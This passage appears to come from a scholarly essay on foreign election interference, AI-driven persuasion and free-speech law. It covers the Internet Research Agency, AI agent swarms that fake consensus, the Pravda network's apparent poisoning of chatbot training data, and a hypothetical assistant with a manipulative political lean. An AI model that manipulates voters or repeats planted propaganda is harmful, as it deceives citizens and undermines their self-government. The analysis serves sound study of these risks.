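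Tsagourias would close the gap by treating coercion as control. On his view, a state can take control of another people's decision by manipulating how they form their will, even if they seem to choose freely. The state must intend this, and the interference must be fairly severe. The victims need not know about it at the time, and a failed attempt can count. True information can be part of such an operation if it is presented in a fabricated context, which might cover the invented farmers.

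But "control" exaggerates what most operations achieve. If the farmers' posts change one vote in a thousand, the foreign government has influenced the referendum without controlling it. Tsagourias could reply that the government was *trying* to take control, but it may only have hoped to win a few votes.

### Outsiders posing as insiders

Ohlin thinks self-determination explains the wrong better than the rule against intervention does. In 2017 he argued that Russia had substituted its own will for that of the American people. To show this, he had to compare the election with what would have happened without Russia, and he suggested that it would have gone quite differently. His argument therefore also depends on Russia's influence having been large.

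Ohlin's chapter *Election Interference* treats foreign interference as a violation of a people's rules about who belongs to it and who may take part in its decisions, especially when outsiders pretend to be insiders. These rules cover who can vote and who can give money to campaigns, and they require agents of foreign governments to identify themselves when they lobby. Ohlin sees nothing wrong with a foreign government openly supporting a candidate, but he thinks it violates self-determination when it does so "systematically, surreptitiously, and covertly", whichever candidate benefits.

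The invented farmers break the membership rules even though their messages are true. Readers of a real farmer's post learn that somebody who makes a living from sheep, and will have to live with the result, wants to join. Two thousand such posts suggest that the view is common among farmers. Readers who check the facts about subsidies will find them correct but will still be wrong about who supports joining. By the definitions used here, the foreign government has deceived them, and it has also manipulated them if it relied on their tendency to follow a crowd.

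### What outsiders may say openly

Voters often benefit from hearing from foreigners. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quoted by Outside the Beltway, points out that an idea's origin has no bearing on its validity, and that the founders of the United States took many of their ideals from French and British thinkers. In the referendum, a sheep farmer from a member country may be the best person to ask whether the subsidies arrive on time.

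In *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that everyone who bears the consequences of a decision should have a say in it, not just a chance to comment, and that American presidential elections affect most of the world. He thinks other countries interfere mainly because they have a stake in the result but no formal voice. He proposes, among other things, requiring American media to carry some foreign journalism.

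MacIntosh also doubts that secrecy is what makes interference wrong. Suppose Vladimir Putin has an excellent argument for a project that would benefit both Russia and the United States, but Americans would reject it if they knew it came from him. Hiding his name might help them judge the argument on its merits. Openness isn't enough to protect voters either, since hundreds of signed adverts can wear people down by repetition.

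The Putin example is a better defence of anonymity than of impersonation. Readers of an unsigned article can judge the argument without knowing its source, but when the author is an invented farmer, they are asked to trust a false one. MacIntosh's point about stakes is stronger, but it doesn't show that a government may secretly give itself a say. A government that runs fake accounts may not speak for the foreigners who have most at stake, particularly if they cannot vote it out.

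### Foreignness, concealment and manipulation

Most notorious operations are foreign, concealed and manipulative all at once, so it helps to compare cases that have only some of these features.

| Campaign for joining | Foreign | Concealed | Manipulative | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring minister signs an article with sound arguments | Yes | No | No | None |
| The neighbouring government makes the same arguments through invented farmers | Yes | Yes | Perhaps slightly | Outsiders took part as if they were citizens |
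| A domestic lobby group uses the same invented farmers | No | Yes | Perhaps slightly | It lied about who supports joining |
| The neighbouring government signs adverts designed to cause panic | Yes | No | Yes | It exploited voters' fears |

Citizens have no complaint about influence merely because it is foreign. Concealment and manipulation are objectionable whoever is responsible, but concealment is worse when the source is foreign. A citizen has a right to take part in the debate and may have a good reason to hide her name, such as an employer who would sack her. A foreign government has no right to take part, and it is much harder to hold to account than a domestic lobby group. Ohlin supports American indictments of foreign operatives because they inform the public, though he accepts that the accused will probably never face trial.

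Whether a message is foreign matters less for manipulation. A frightening advert exploits people's reasoning in the same way no matter who signs it, and a voter who knows that a foreign government paid for it may be harder to frighten.

Foreign influence is harder to separate from domestic politics when insiders and outsiders work together. In the "Do So!" campaign, a British firm secretly promoted a Trinidadian protest, allegedly with a local politician's money. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a BBC reporter went undercover in a Russian-funded network that promised Moldovans about $170 a month to post propaganda against the pro-European governing party. The network told them to write their posts with ChatGPT. The people posting were real citizens, but their readers could not tell who was paying them. A rule against outsiders posing as insiders therefore has to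 cover the people who direct a campaign as well as those who post the messages.

### When subversion might be justified

The philosopher Cécile Fabre thinks some interference is justified even when it is covert. Fabre (2018), in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, imagines that Jones, the president of a country called Blue, has ordered an invasion of a neighbour and will continue it if he wins re-election. His opponent, Smith, would stop it and negotiate. Fabre argues roughly as follows:

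1. People have democratic rights only to the extent that exercising them makes it more likely that they will respect everyone's human rights, including those of foreigners.
2. So voters have no right to authorise mass violations of human rights.
3. Voters who use their votes for that purpose forfeit their democratic rights.
4. So the neighbour does not wrong Jones's supporters if it stops them from re-electing him.

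The neighbour could run propaganda or finance Smith's campaign. More controversially, Fabre thinks it could be justified in tampering with the vote. She compares this to self-defence, in which an attacker forfeits the right not to be harmed. Her real-world example is the Yugoslav election of 2000, in which American support helped the opposition to Slobodan Milošević, whom an international tribunal had already indicted for crimes against humanity.

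Some of Jones's supporters might hate the war but want his welfare reforms. Fabre accepts that interference may infringe their rights, but argues that it can still be justified, in the same way that a war can be just even though it harms innocent people.

She defends only a *pro tanto* justification, which other considerations may outweigh. Disinformation and hacking could destroy so much trust in elections that economic sanctions would be better, or even "a very quick war". The argument also doesn't justify what the government behind the invented farmers did, since its neighbour would not violate anybody's human rights by staying out of a customs union.

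In practice, the state that wants to interfere also judges whether its cause is good enough. Ohlin suggests that Russia may have seen a Clinton presidency as a threat to its regime's survival. Fabre could reply that an argument isn't wrong just because governments will abuse it, and that they abuse the right of self-defence too. But other countries can see an invasion and judge whether the response was justified, whereas they can't judge covert interference until it is over.

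### The charge of hypocrisy

Many states that condemn interference also practise it. Bubeck and Marinov report in *Process or Candidate* that outsiders intervene in about one in three elections. MacIntosh cites reports that the United States has interfered in other countries more than 80 times in the past century, at least three times as often as Russia.

Ohlin replies that a country can be the victim of the same kind of wrong it has committed against others. He also distinguishes interference that supports democratic self-government from interference that frustrates it, though he acknowledges that the United States has sometimes frustrated it to help friendly regimes. MacIntosh counters that interfering with the United States now might redress its past wrongs. But if the United States once helped to overthrow a Latin American democracy, it owes redress to the people of that country, and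 Russia cannot obtain it for them by posing as Americans.

Hypocrisy matters more in law than in ethics, because customary international law develops from what states do and what they accept as binding. In 2016 President Obama said Russia had violated "established international norms of behavior" but did not call its actions illegal. Ohlin suspects that the Obama administration may have wanted to keep the option of doing something similar. A state that keeps that option makes it harder to establish a rule that would protect its own voters.

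### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 campaign. Some of its posts said the election was rigged and urged Black Americans to boycott it. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years.

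In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues examined whether the campaign affected voters. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected posts from the accounts these users followed. They estimated that the agency's posts could have reached about 32 million Americans on Twitter.

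The posts were a tiny part of what most of these users saw. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

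Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. Even if 0.78% of them, the upper end of that interval, had switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates across the whole electorate would have moved by only about a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton needed both Wisconsin and other states to win the election.

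The study was not an experiment, so another factor could have hidden an effect. It also didn't cover Facebook or the hacked emails, which also reached voters through ordinary news reports. But the findings still make it hard to believe that the agency's tweets decided the election. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led some to doubt that Trump's presidency was legitimate.

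### Swarms and false fronts

The agency depended on human staff, who could write only so many posts and test only so many approaches. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) warns that AI can remove these limits. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older bot networks could be detected because they posted the same thing at the same time.

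Schroeder and colleagues worry most about fabricated consensus. A swarm could make an opinion seem popular in many communities at once, and people who tend to follow those around them might adopt it. This would exploit correlation neglect, because people would treat posts from one source as independent opinions. The invented farmers would be far more convincing if each had years of ordinary posts about lambing and the weather.

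Most of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Lower writing costs would not have solved all of the Internet Research Agency's problems, since its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with it. A swarm that could win acceptance among undecided voters would be more dangerous than one that just posted more.

The operations that AI companies have caught look more conventional. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute in Israel with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Accounts from Russia promoted the institute, but the campaign apparently reached fairly small audiences. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported a Russian operation in Latin America and an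 Iranian one that used invented journalists. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped link them to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The Latin American operation mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, but parts of it seemed to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own honest research. This case resembles that of the invented farmers, except that the researchers were real and the operation deceived them too.

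An operation that OpenAI traced to China is a better test of whether concealment matters when the message may be true. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes ChatGPT accounts that wrote comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, and many Americans were already making the same complaint. The operators wronged these Americans partly by making their real concern look like foreign propaganda. OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs data centres, so readers have reason to want outside researchers to check its evidence.

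Reports like these cover only what companies detect and choose to publish. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) says they provide a "glimpse" of foreign tactics. An operation that runs its own open-weight model may never appear in them.

### Feeding propaganda to chatbots

Some propaganda may be aimed at language models. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, republishes the same articles across hundreds of addresses. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so Schroeder and colleagues think the network mainly targets the software that collects training text for language models. They worry that models will learn the network's false claims and repeat them to users.

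Researchers disagree about whether this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In some of its questions, NewsGuard treated a false claim as true or asked for an article promoting it. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They concluded that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reliable ones have not covered the subject. If they are right, the network has exploited gaps in the news more than it has corrupted the models. A false answer is just as bad for a voter either way, but better reporting might fix the problem without retraining the models.

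A case from the 2026 midterms also suggests that AI tools can pick up falsehoods through search. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. The article appeared less than two weeks after the video, so the tools had presumably found the claims online rather than learned them in training.

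This conceals the foreign source unusually well. A voter who sees a suspicious video can ask who made it, but if her usual assistant gives her the same claim in its own words, she may not realise that it came from a foreign source. The company behind the assistant may not know either.

### Operations that fail

An outsider who uses false papers to vote in a village meeting wrongs the villagers even if his side loses heavily, because he has taken a say that belonged to them. If someone stops him at the door, he has only tried to take it.

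An influence operation can fail to reach people, or reach them and fail to persuade them. The Internet Research Agency may have persuaded hardly anyone, but its posts appeared in millions of feeds as the views of fellow Americans. The fake Israeli institute had small audiences, so it came closer to failing to reach people at all. Benn and Lazar claim that a low chance of success makes manipulation less wrong, but this does little to excuse the agency, which had a very good chance of passing for American even if it had little chance of changing any particular vote.

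If only distorted results matter, the agency did little wrong on Twitter. On Ohlin's membership view, it violated Americans' right to self-determination as soon as it joined their debate under false identities, though such a violation can be minor. A hundred fake accounts that nobody reads justify deleting the accounts and perhaps imposing sanctions, but not doubting who won the election. Annulling an election, as Romania did in 2024, needs a much stronger justification than proof that an operation took place.

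Ohlin wants governments to expose covert operations before the election is over, so that voters can take the information into account. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. An official who announces a foreign operation should therefore say how many people it seems to have reached, if anyone knows. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that an operation's reach was becoming harder to find out before the 2026 midterms, as cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies weakened.

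## The free speech objections

Suppose the parliament of the customs-union country concludes that the assistant's lean wronged the public, so it bans AI companies from manipulating voters and sets up a commission to fine those that do. Someone could agree that the company behaved badly and still oppose this law, because a state isn't entitled to forbid everything that is wrong. A politician who breaks a promise to his voters wrongs them, but few people would want to prosecute him for it.

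Opponents of the law could appeal to truth, to voters' autonomy, to self-government or to distrust of officials. Mass persuasion by AI weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

### Answering bad speech with more speech

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument from truth in *On Liberty* (1859). A suppressed opinion may be true, and officials who rule this out assume they cannot be wrong. It may also be partly true. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought a similar idea into American law, writing that the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance in "the competition of the market". Justice Louis Brandeis added in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence", as long as there is time for discussion to expose it.

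Counterspeech worked well against Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. People soon exposed and ridiculed him. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law he had been convicted under, and four justices suggested that a public database of medal winners would deter such lies.

Alvarez lied in front of people who could check his claim, whereas a chatbot makes a great many claims in private. The AI that outperformed elite debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so 100,000 conversations would contain 3.7 million. Even if only one in a hundred was new, a fact-checker who checked five each working day would need about 30 years to get through them. Wu argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* that speech is no longer scarce but listeners' attention is, so a correction can be freely available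 and still reach nobody.

AI also makes it easier to reply. A voter can ask a second assistant to check what the first one told her, though she has to think of doing so. If journalists can find out what a campaign has instructed its chatbot to argue, they can answer those arguments without responding to every conversation. Mill's argument therefore still counts against banning a chatbot's claims, but it also supports making them public.

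Counter-speech is less useful against the customs-union assistant because its output contains nothing false. A newspaper could report that the output is slanted, but warning people about the bias did not help in the experiments with biased writing suggestions.

### The right to be persuaded

In 1972, T. M. Scanlon defended a stricter principle, that the state may not restrict speech on the grounds that it will give people false beliefs or persuade them that a harmful act is worth doing. The state may still stop someone from publishing a recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to do harm rather than a reason to do it. He argued that people who see themselves as autonomous could not let the state decide which arguments they may hear.

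This is a strong objection to any law that treats votes for the customs union as the harm. If an assistant persuades voters to join with arguments they have weighed, the state should not protect them from their own conclusion, even if joining will ruin the sheep farmers.

The principle gives less protection to influence that gets around a voter's judgement, because its purpose is to respect that judgement. A rule requiring the assistant to present the arguments in random order would not keep anyone from hearing any of them. Scanlon later decided the principle was too rigid, partly because it made it hard to justify laws against deceptive advertising. In 1979 he instead weighed the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, including the interest audiences have in good conditions for making up their minds.

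Both versions assume that rational persuasion is the innocent kind of influence. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) challenge this in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*. They describe four conditions that together are enough for persuasion to count as rational, then argue that some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong can also be present in rational persuasion, especially online. For example, Ben treats Anna badly if he keeps arguing for a career she has asked him not to discuss, even if his arguments are sound.

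A published reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), blames the online environment. It describes someone choosing between two diets, each supported by scientific arguments. She cannot judge which arguments are stronger, so she may follow whichever side reaches her first. This would still count as rational persuasion on Mitchell and Douglas's account. The customs-union assistant works similarly, so whether it manipulates anyone depends on which definition of manipulation a court adopts.

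If Mitchell and Douglas are right, parliament cannot justify its law just by showing that the assistant wronged its users, because the same reasoning would also justify banning some sound arguments.

### Open debate and the authority of law

The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn thought that free speech exists for the sake of self-government. In a 1948 book, he used the town meeting as his model, where citizens gather to decide something and a moderator keeps order. The moderator may stop people from rambling, but not from defending an unpopular side. Meiklejohn's concern was "not that everyone shall speak, but that everything worth saying shall be said".

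The legal scholar Robert Post also emphasizes self-government but rejects the idea of a moderator, because a moderator enforces an agenda and citizens in a democracy argue about the agenda itself. Post thinks citizens can regard the law as their own only if they are free to take part in forming public opinion and the state responds to that opinion. If the state silences a citizen, she has less reason to accept the result of a vote, even if her view would have lost anyway.

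For Meiklejohn, the assistant is a poor moderator because it lets both sides speak but always calls the objectors last, after half the audience has left. For Post, the commission would be worse, since it would be a moderator with legal powers over ten million people. But Post's theory gives little protection to the assistant, which is not a citizen and will not have to live under the law. It also does not protect 2,000 invented farmers, who crowd out people whose participation matters. The theory fits better with rules about who is speaking than with rules about how vividly they may speak.

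American judges have relied heavily on the marketplace metaphor. In *Beyond the Marketplace of Ideas*, Ardia (2022) argues that they should give more weight to self-government. This would make damage to public debate easier to recognise in law, but it would also make judges more suspicious of officials who want to manage that debate.

### Who would police manipulation

The argument from distrust holds that officials are bad judges of political speech because they have a stake in it, so a power to punish manipulation will sooner or later become a power to punish opponents. This argument applies even if the speech has no value. Helen Norton, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies*, points out that the American tradition includes distrust of the people as well as of the government. Governments exist largely because people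 do not trust each other. Anyone arguing from distrust therefore has to compare the regulator with the company it would regulate, which is unelected and also has its own interests.

Montana's law on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, gives this distrust some support. A political committee sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but in September 2026 a federal court still barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee. The flyers may well have misled people, but politicians had used the law against a critic, who had to go to court during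 an election year.

AI companies have already faced similar pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general used an ordinary consumer-protection law to demand documents from four of them after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

Later that month, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

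Neutrality and truthfulness are reasonable things to want from an assistant, and OpenAI and Anthropic promise something similar. But the order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts that distort models, and it lists no conservative ideas. A developer who wants government business can easily see that a left-leaning model will cause trouble. People who raise the distrust objection expect this kind of one-sidedness when a politician gets to define manipulation.

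The order only partly tests the objection, because it covers only what the government buys. It says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets vendors comply partly by disclosing their instructions and evaluations. A company could sell agencies a separate version, but training separate models is expensive, so one large customer's demands may affect what everybody else gets.

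The Missouri demand and the order also show that officials can pressure AI companies without a law against manipulation, so defeating the customs-union bill would not remove that danger. Techdirt's *1st amendment* page describes a bipartisan bill, the JAWBONE Act of June 2026, aimed at officials who pressure platforms to suppress speech. American law already distinguishes persuading a platform from coercing it, but people have few remedies when officials suppress their speech.

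Critics of AI companies share some of the worry. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. She also thought it was too simple to treat either all or none of a chatbot's output as protected speech.

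### Manipulation and heated argument

The commission would need to distinguish the assistant from a farmer who shouts at a rally that the treaty will bury the countryside. The farmer exploits fear and gives no figures, so he may be more manipulative than the assistant under the working definition. A law that covered him would also cover much of democratic politics.

Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, thinks the law seldom polices manipulation as such because it has too many shades and because societies committed to free markets and free expression find it very hard to regulate. He sees a stronger case for a legal response when the manipulator's motives are more selfish and when the manipulation is more successful at bypassing people's deliberation. Both tests could apply to a company that sells slanted answers to the highest bidder, but they are harder to apply to politics, where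 nearly everyone accuses the other side of selfish motives.

Norton is more optimistic. She argues that manipulation can harm people in ways that coercion and deception do not, and that preventing these harms can justify carefully limited laws. Some manipulative designs may also be conduct rather than speech. For example, a company that hides the button for cancelling a subscription in its app is not expressing an opinion, while a writer choosing the order of arguments in an essay comes much closer to doing so.

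Mill thought the circumstances in which something is said could matter more than the words. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A workable law could also target circumstances that officials can check without judging the argument, such as a false identity, a hidden sponsor or a chatbot that claims to be human. It would cover the invented farmers but not the shouting one. It would also miss the customs-union assistant, whose users know they are talking to an AI and know which company made it.

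### Speech without a speaker

The company might object that its assistant's answers are protected speech. Salib (2024) describes a growing number of scholars who assume that AI output must be somebody's speech and disagree only about whose. Toni Massaro and Norton have argued that existing law does not rule out speech rights for sufficiently advanced AI systems. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the output to the programmers.

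Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the law can protect AI output without giving software any rights. Companies express themselves through the answers they train a model to give. Users have a right to receive information, and they use AI to produce their own speech. Volokh adds in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that existing exceptions, such as defamation, still apply.

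Salib rejects the whole approach because he thinks neither the programmer nor the user communicates anything through words that neither chose. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) similarly criticizes free speech law for becoming detached from human speakers and listeners. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold replies that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative, letting the government determine what AI says, would clearly be worse. Barthold now works for NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound.

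Users' interests seem the best basis for protecting an assistant's speech. If a government forbade an assistant to explain the case against the customs union, the main victims would be the voters who wanted to hear it, whether or not anyone at the company held that view. But users' interests can also justify regulation. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, Norton discusses a theory by Ron Collins and David Skover that protects robots' speech because it is useful to listeners. Speech that misleads or manipulates listeners is not useful in that way, so the theory gives much less support to a right to manipulate than to a right to inform.

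Courts have barely begun to decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

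OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. xAI has challenged a Minnesota law that lets the state seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its technology to make fake nude images of real people. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued so late (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), but a federal appeals court put it on hold in October 2026 (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Kosseff's *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) says the appeal may settle whether AI companies can be liable for output they neither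 intended nor knew about. None of these cases is about political persuasion, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind of speech.

### Feeds and foreign owners in the Supreme Court

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere merely to create a better balance of opinion. The majority left open whether the same is true of a feed that only responds to what users do.

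If a court applied this reasoning to AI assistants, the customs-union company would have a good claim to protection for a lean it chose deliberately, as a newspaper editor might, and a weaker claim for one that came from users' ratings without anyone noticing. The company would therefore have its strongest legal defence when it was most to blame.

Lower courts are still working out the questions *Moody* left open. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected by the First Amendment but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling. Under the court's reasoning, the news app that filled up with angry headlines would have little protection.

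*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) came closer to mass manipulation. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government feared that China could collect data on 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. A court of appeals accepted both reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the law because of the data alone, concluding that Congress would have passed it for that reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court did not rely on the danger of manipulation, remarking that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The Court has therefore left it unclear whether preventing manipulation can justify a restriction, even when a foreign government acts in secret and the case for a democratic wrong is relatively strong.

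### Election deepfakes in the lower courts

States have had little success with laws against election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged a California law against "materially deceptive" election content. A judge suspended most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a blunt tool that hinders humorous expression" (The Washington Times, 2024).

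In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that it had not chosen the least restrictive means. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help one. California compared the fakes to fraud, but an intention to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough for fraud, which requires someone to rely on a falsehood and suffer an injury.

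That requirement is a serious obstacle to using fraud law against stochastic manipulation. Nobody could say which voters the customs-union assistant had swayed, and it told all of them the truth. If a state may not forbid fake recordings meant to change votes, it can hardly forbid true arguments presented in a slanted order.

The same judge also struck down a companion law that would have made platforms remove such fakes (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). In January 2026 a judge in Hawaii struck down a law against deceptive media that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters" (Calvert, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, 2026). Almost all political speech tries to change how people vote. Hawaii settled in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, whose lawyers represented the satirical website that had sued (*The Babylon Bee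 Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii*).

Courts have left Minnesota's election deepfake law in place so far without finding it constitutional. A state legislator's request to suspend the law failed because the legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The social media company X challenged the law too, but a judge found that X had not shown the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

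### Responses short of a ban

The legal scholar Julie Cohen describes the conventional view that American courts will quickly strike down most laws against electoral manipulation on platforms if those laws go beyond requiring disclosure of advertising spending. Even if this view is right, it shows only what American judges will allow. Citizens can still condemn the company, stop using its assistant or press it to change, and the state has options other than fining it for manipulation.

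| Response | What it would help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require chatbots to identify themselves and their sponsors | Invented farmers and hidden campaigns | Does little about a lean that users cannot notice |
| Require companies to publish their default instructions and political tests | Claims that opponents never hear about | Companies may choose tests they will pass |
| Give independent researchers samples of answers | Private and tailored messages | Risks exposing users' conversations |
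| Punish lies about when, where and how to vote | People losing their vote | Does not cover persuasion |
| Fund voter guides and rival assistants | Dependence on one company | Officials decide who gets the money |

Disclosure requirements can also raise free speech problems, because they make people say things they would rather not. California's requirement to label parodies was one reason for the first ruling against its deepfake law. But a court refused to suspend another California law, which makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on. xAI appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California is defending the law as a way to inform the public. Laws against lying to voters have limits too. *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* (Cox, 2026) reports that in August 2026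 an appeals court protected a Minnesota group that discouraged people with felony convictions from voting, even though those who are not in prison may vote there.

For the customs-union assistant, publishing tests and giving researchers access look most promising. Both would help outsiders find the lean and reply to it, and neither requires an official to decide what a fair answer is. But the company could still keep the lean after it became public.

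Other countries need not draw the line where American courts do. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) considers AI output under the international right to freedom of expression, which covers seeking and receiving information as well as speaking. The treaty that protects this right allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for certain purposes, including protecting other people's rights. The customs-union parliament could argue that those rights include citizens' right to take part in a fair vote, but it would still have to show that publishing the assistant's answers would not have been enough.

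## How election and platform law treats harm to the public

Several European rules deal with the kind of harm the customs-union assistant causes. One bans manipulative AI, and another requires large platforms to guard against damage to elections. In 2024 a Romanian court cancelled a presidential vote partly because of a campaign on TikTok. American law relies more on controlling money. The rules differ in whom they protect, what somebody has to prove and who may complain.

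### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans a practice that meets four conditions at once:

1. Somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group of persons. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
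4. As a result, the person influenced, somebody else or a whole group suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's 2025 *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how authorities should read these conditions, but they are not binding. Suppose the customs-union country had the same law and guidelines.

The company clearly supplies an AI system. Its assistant doesn't lie or show hidden images, so it could breach the ban only by using "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The guidelines describe these as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. A system that learns to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings can break the ban even if no human intended it, although "merely incidental" manipulation does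 not count if the provider took suitable precautions. An assistant that developed its lean while learning to please users might therefore count as using such techniques.

Material distortion is harder to show. The guidelines tell authorities to consider the average individual within the affected group and to look for a substantial effect on her decision-making, even though "group of persons" could be read to cover an electorate. The average user of the assistant votes as she would have anyway. The lean changed the decisions of 25,000 people, but it is doubtful that it substantially impaired their ability to decide. The company's critics could point to EU consumer law, which the guidelines treat as a source of inspiration. Under that law, even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts a decision, and nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers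 were misled.

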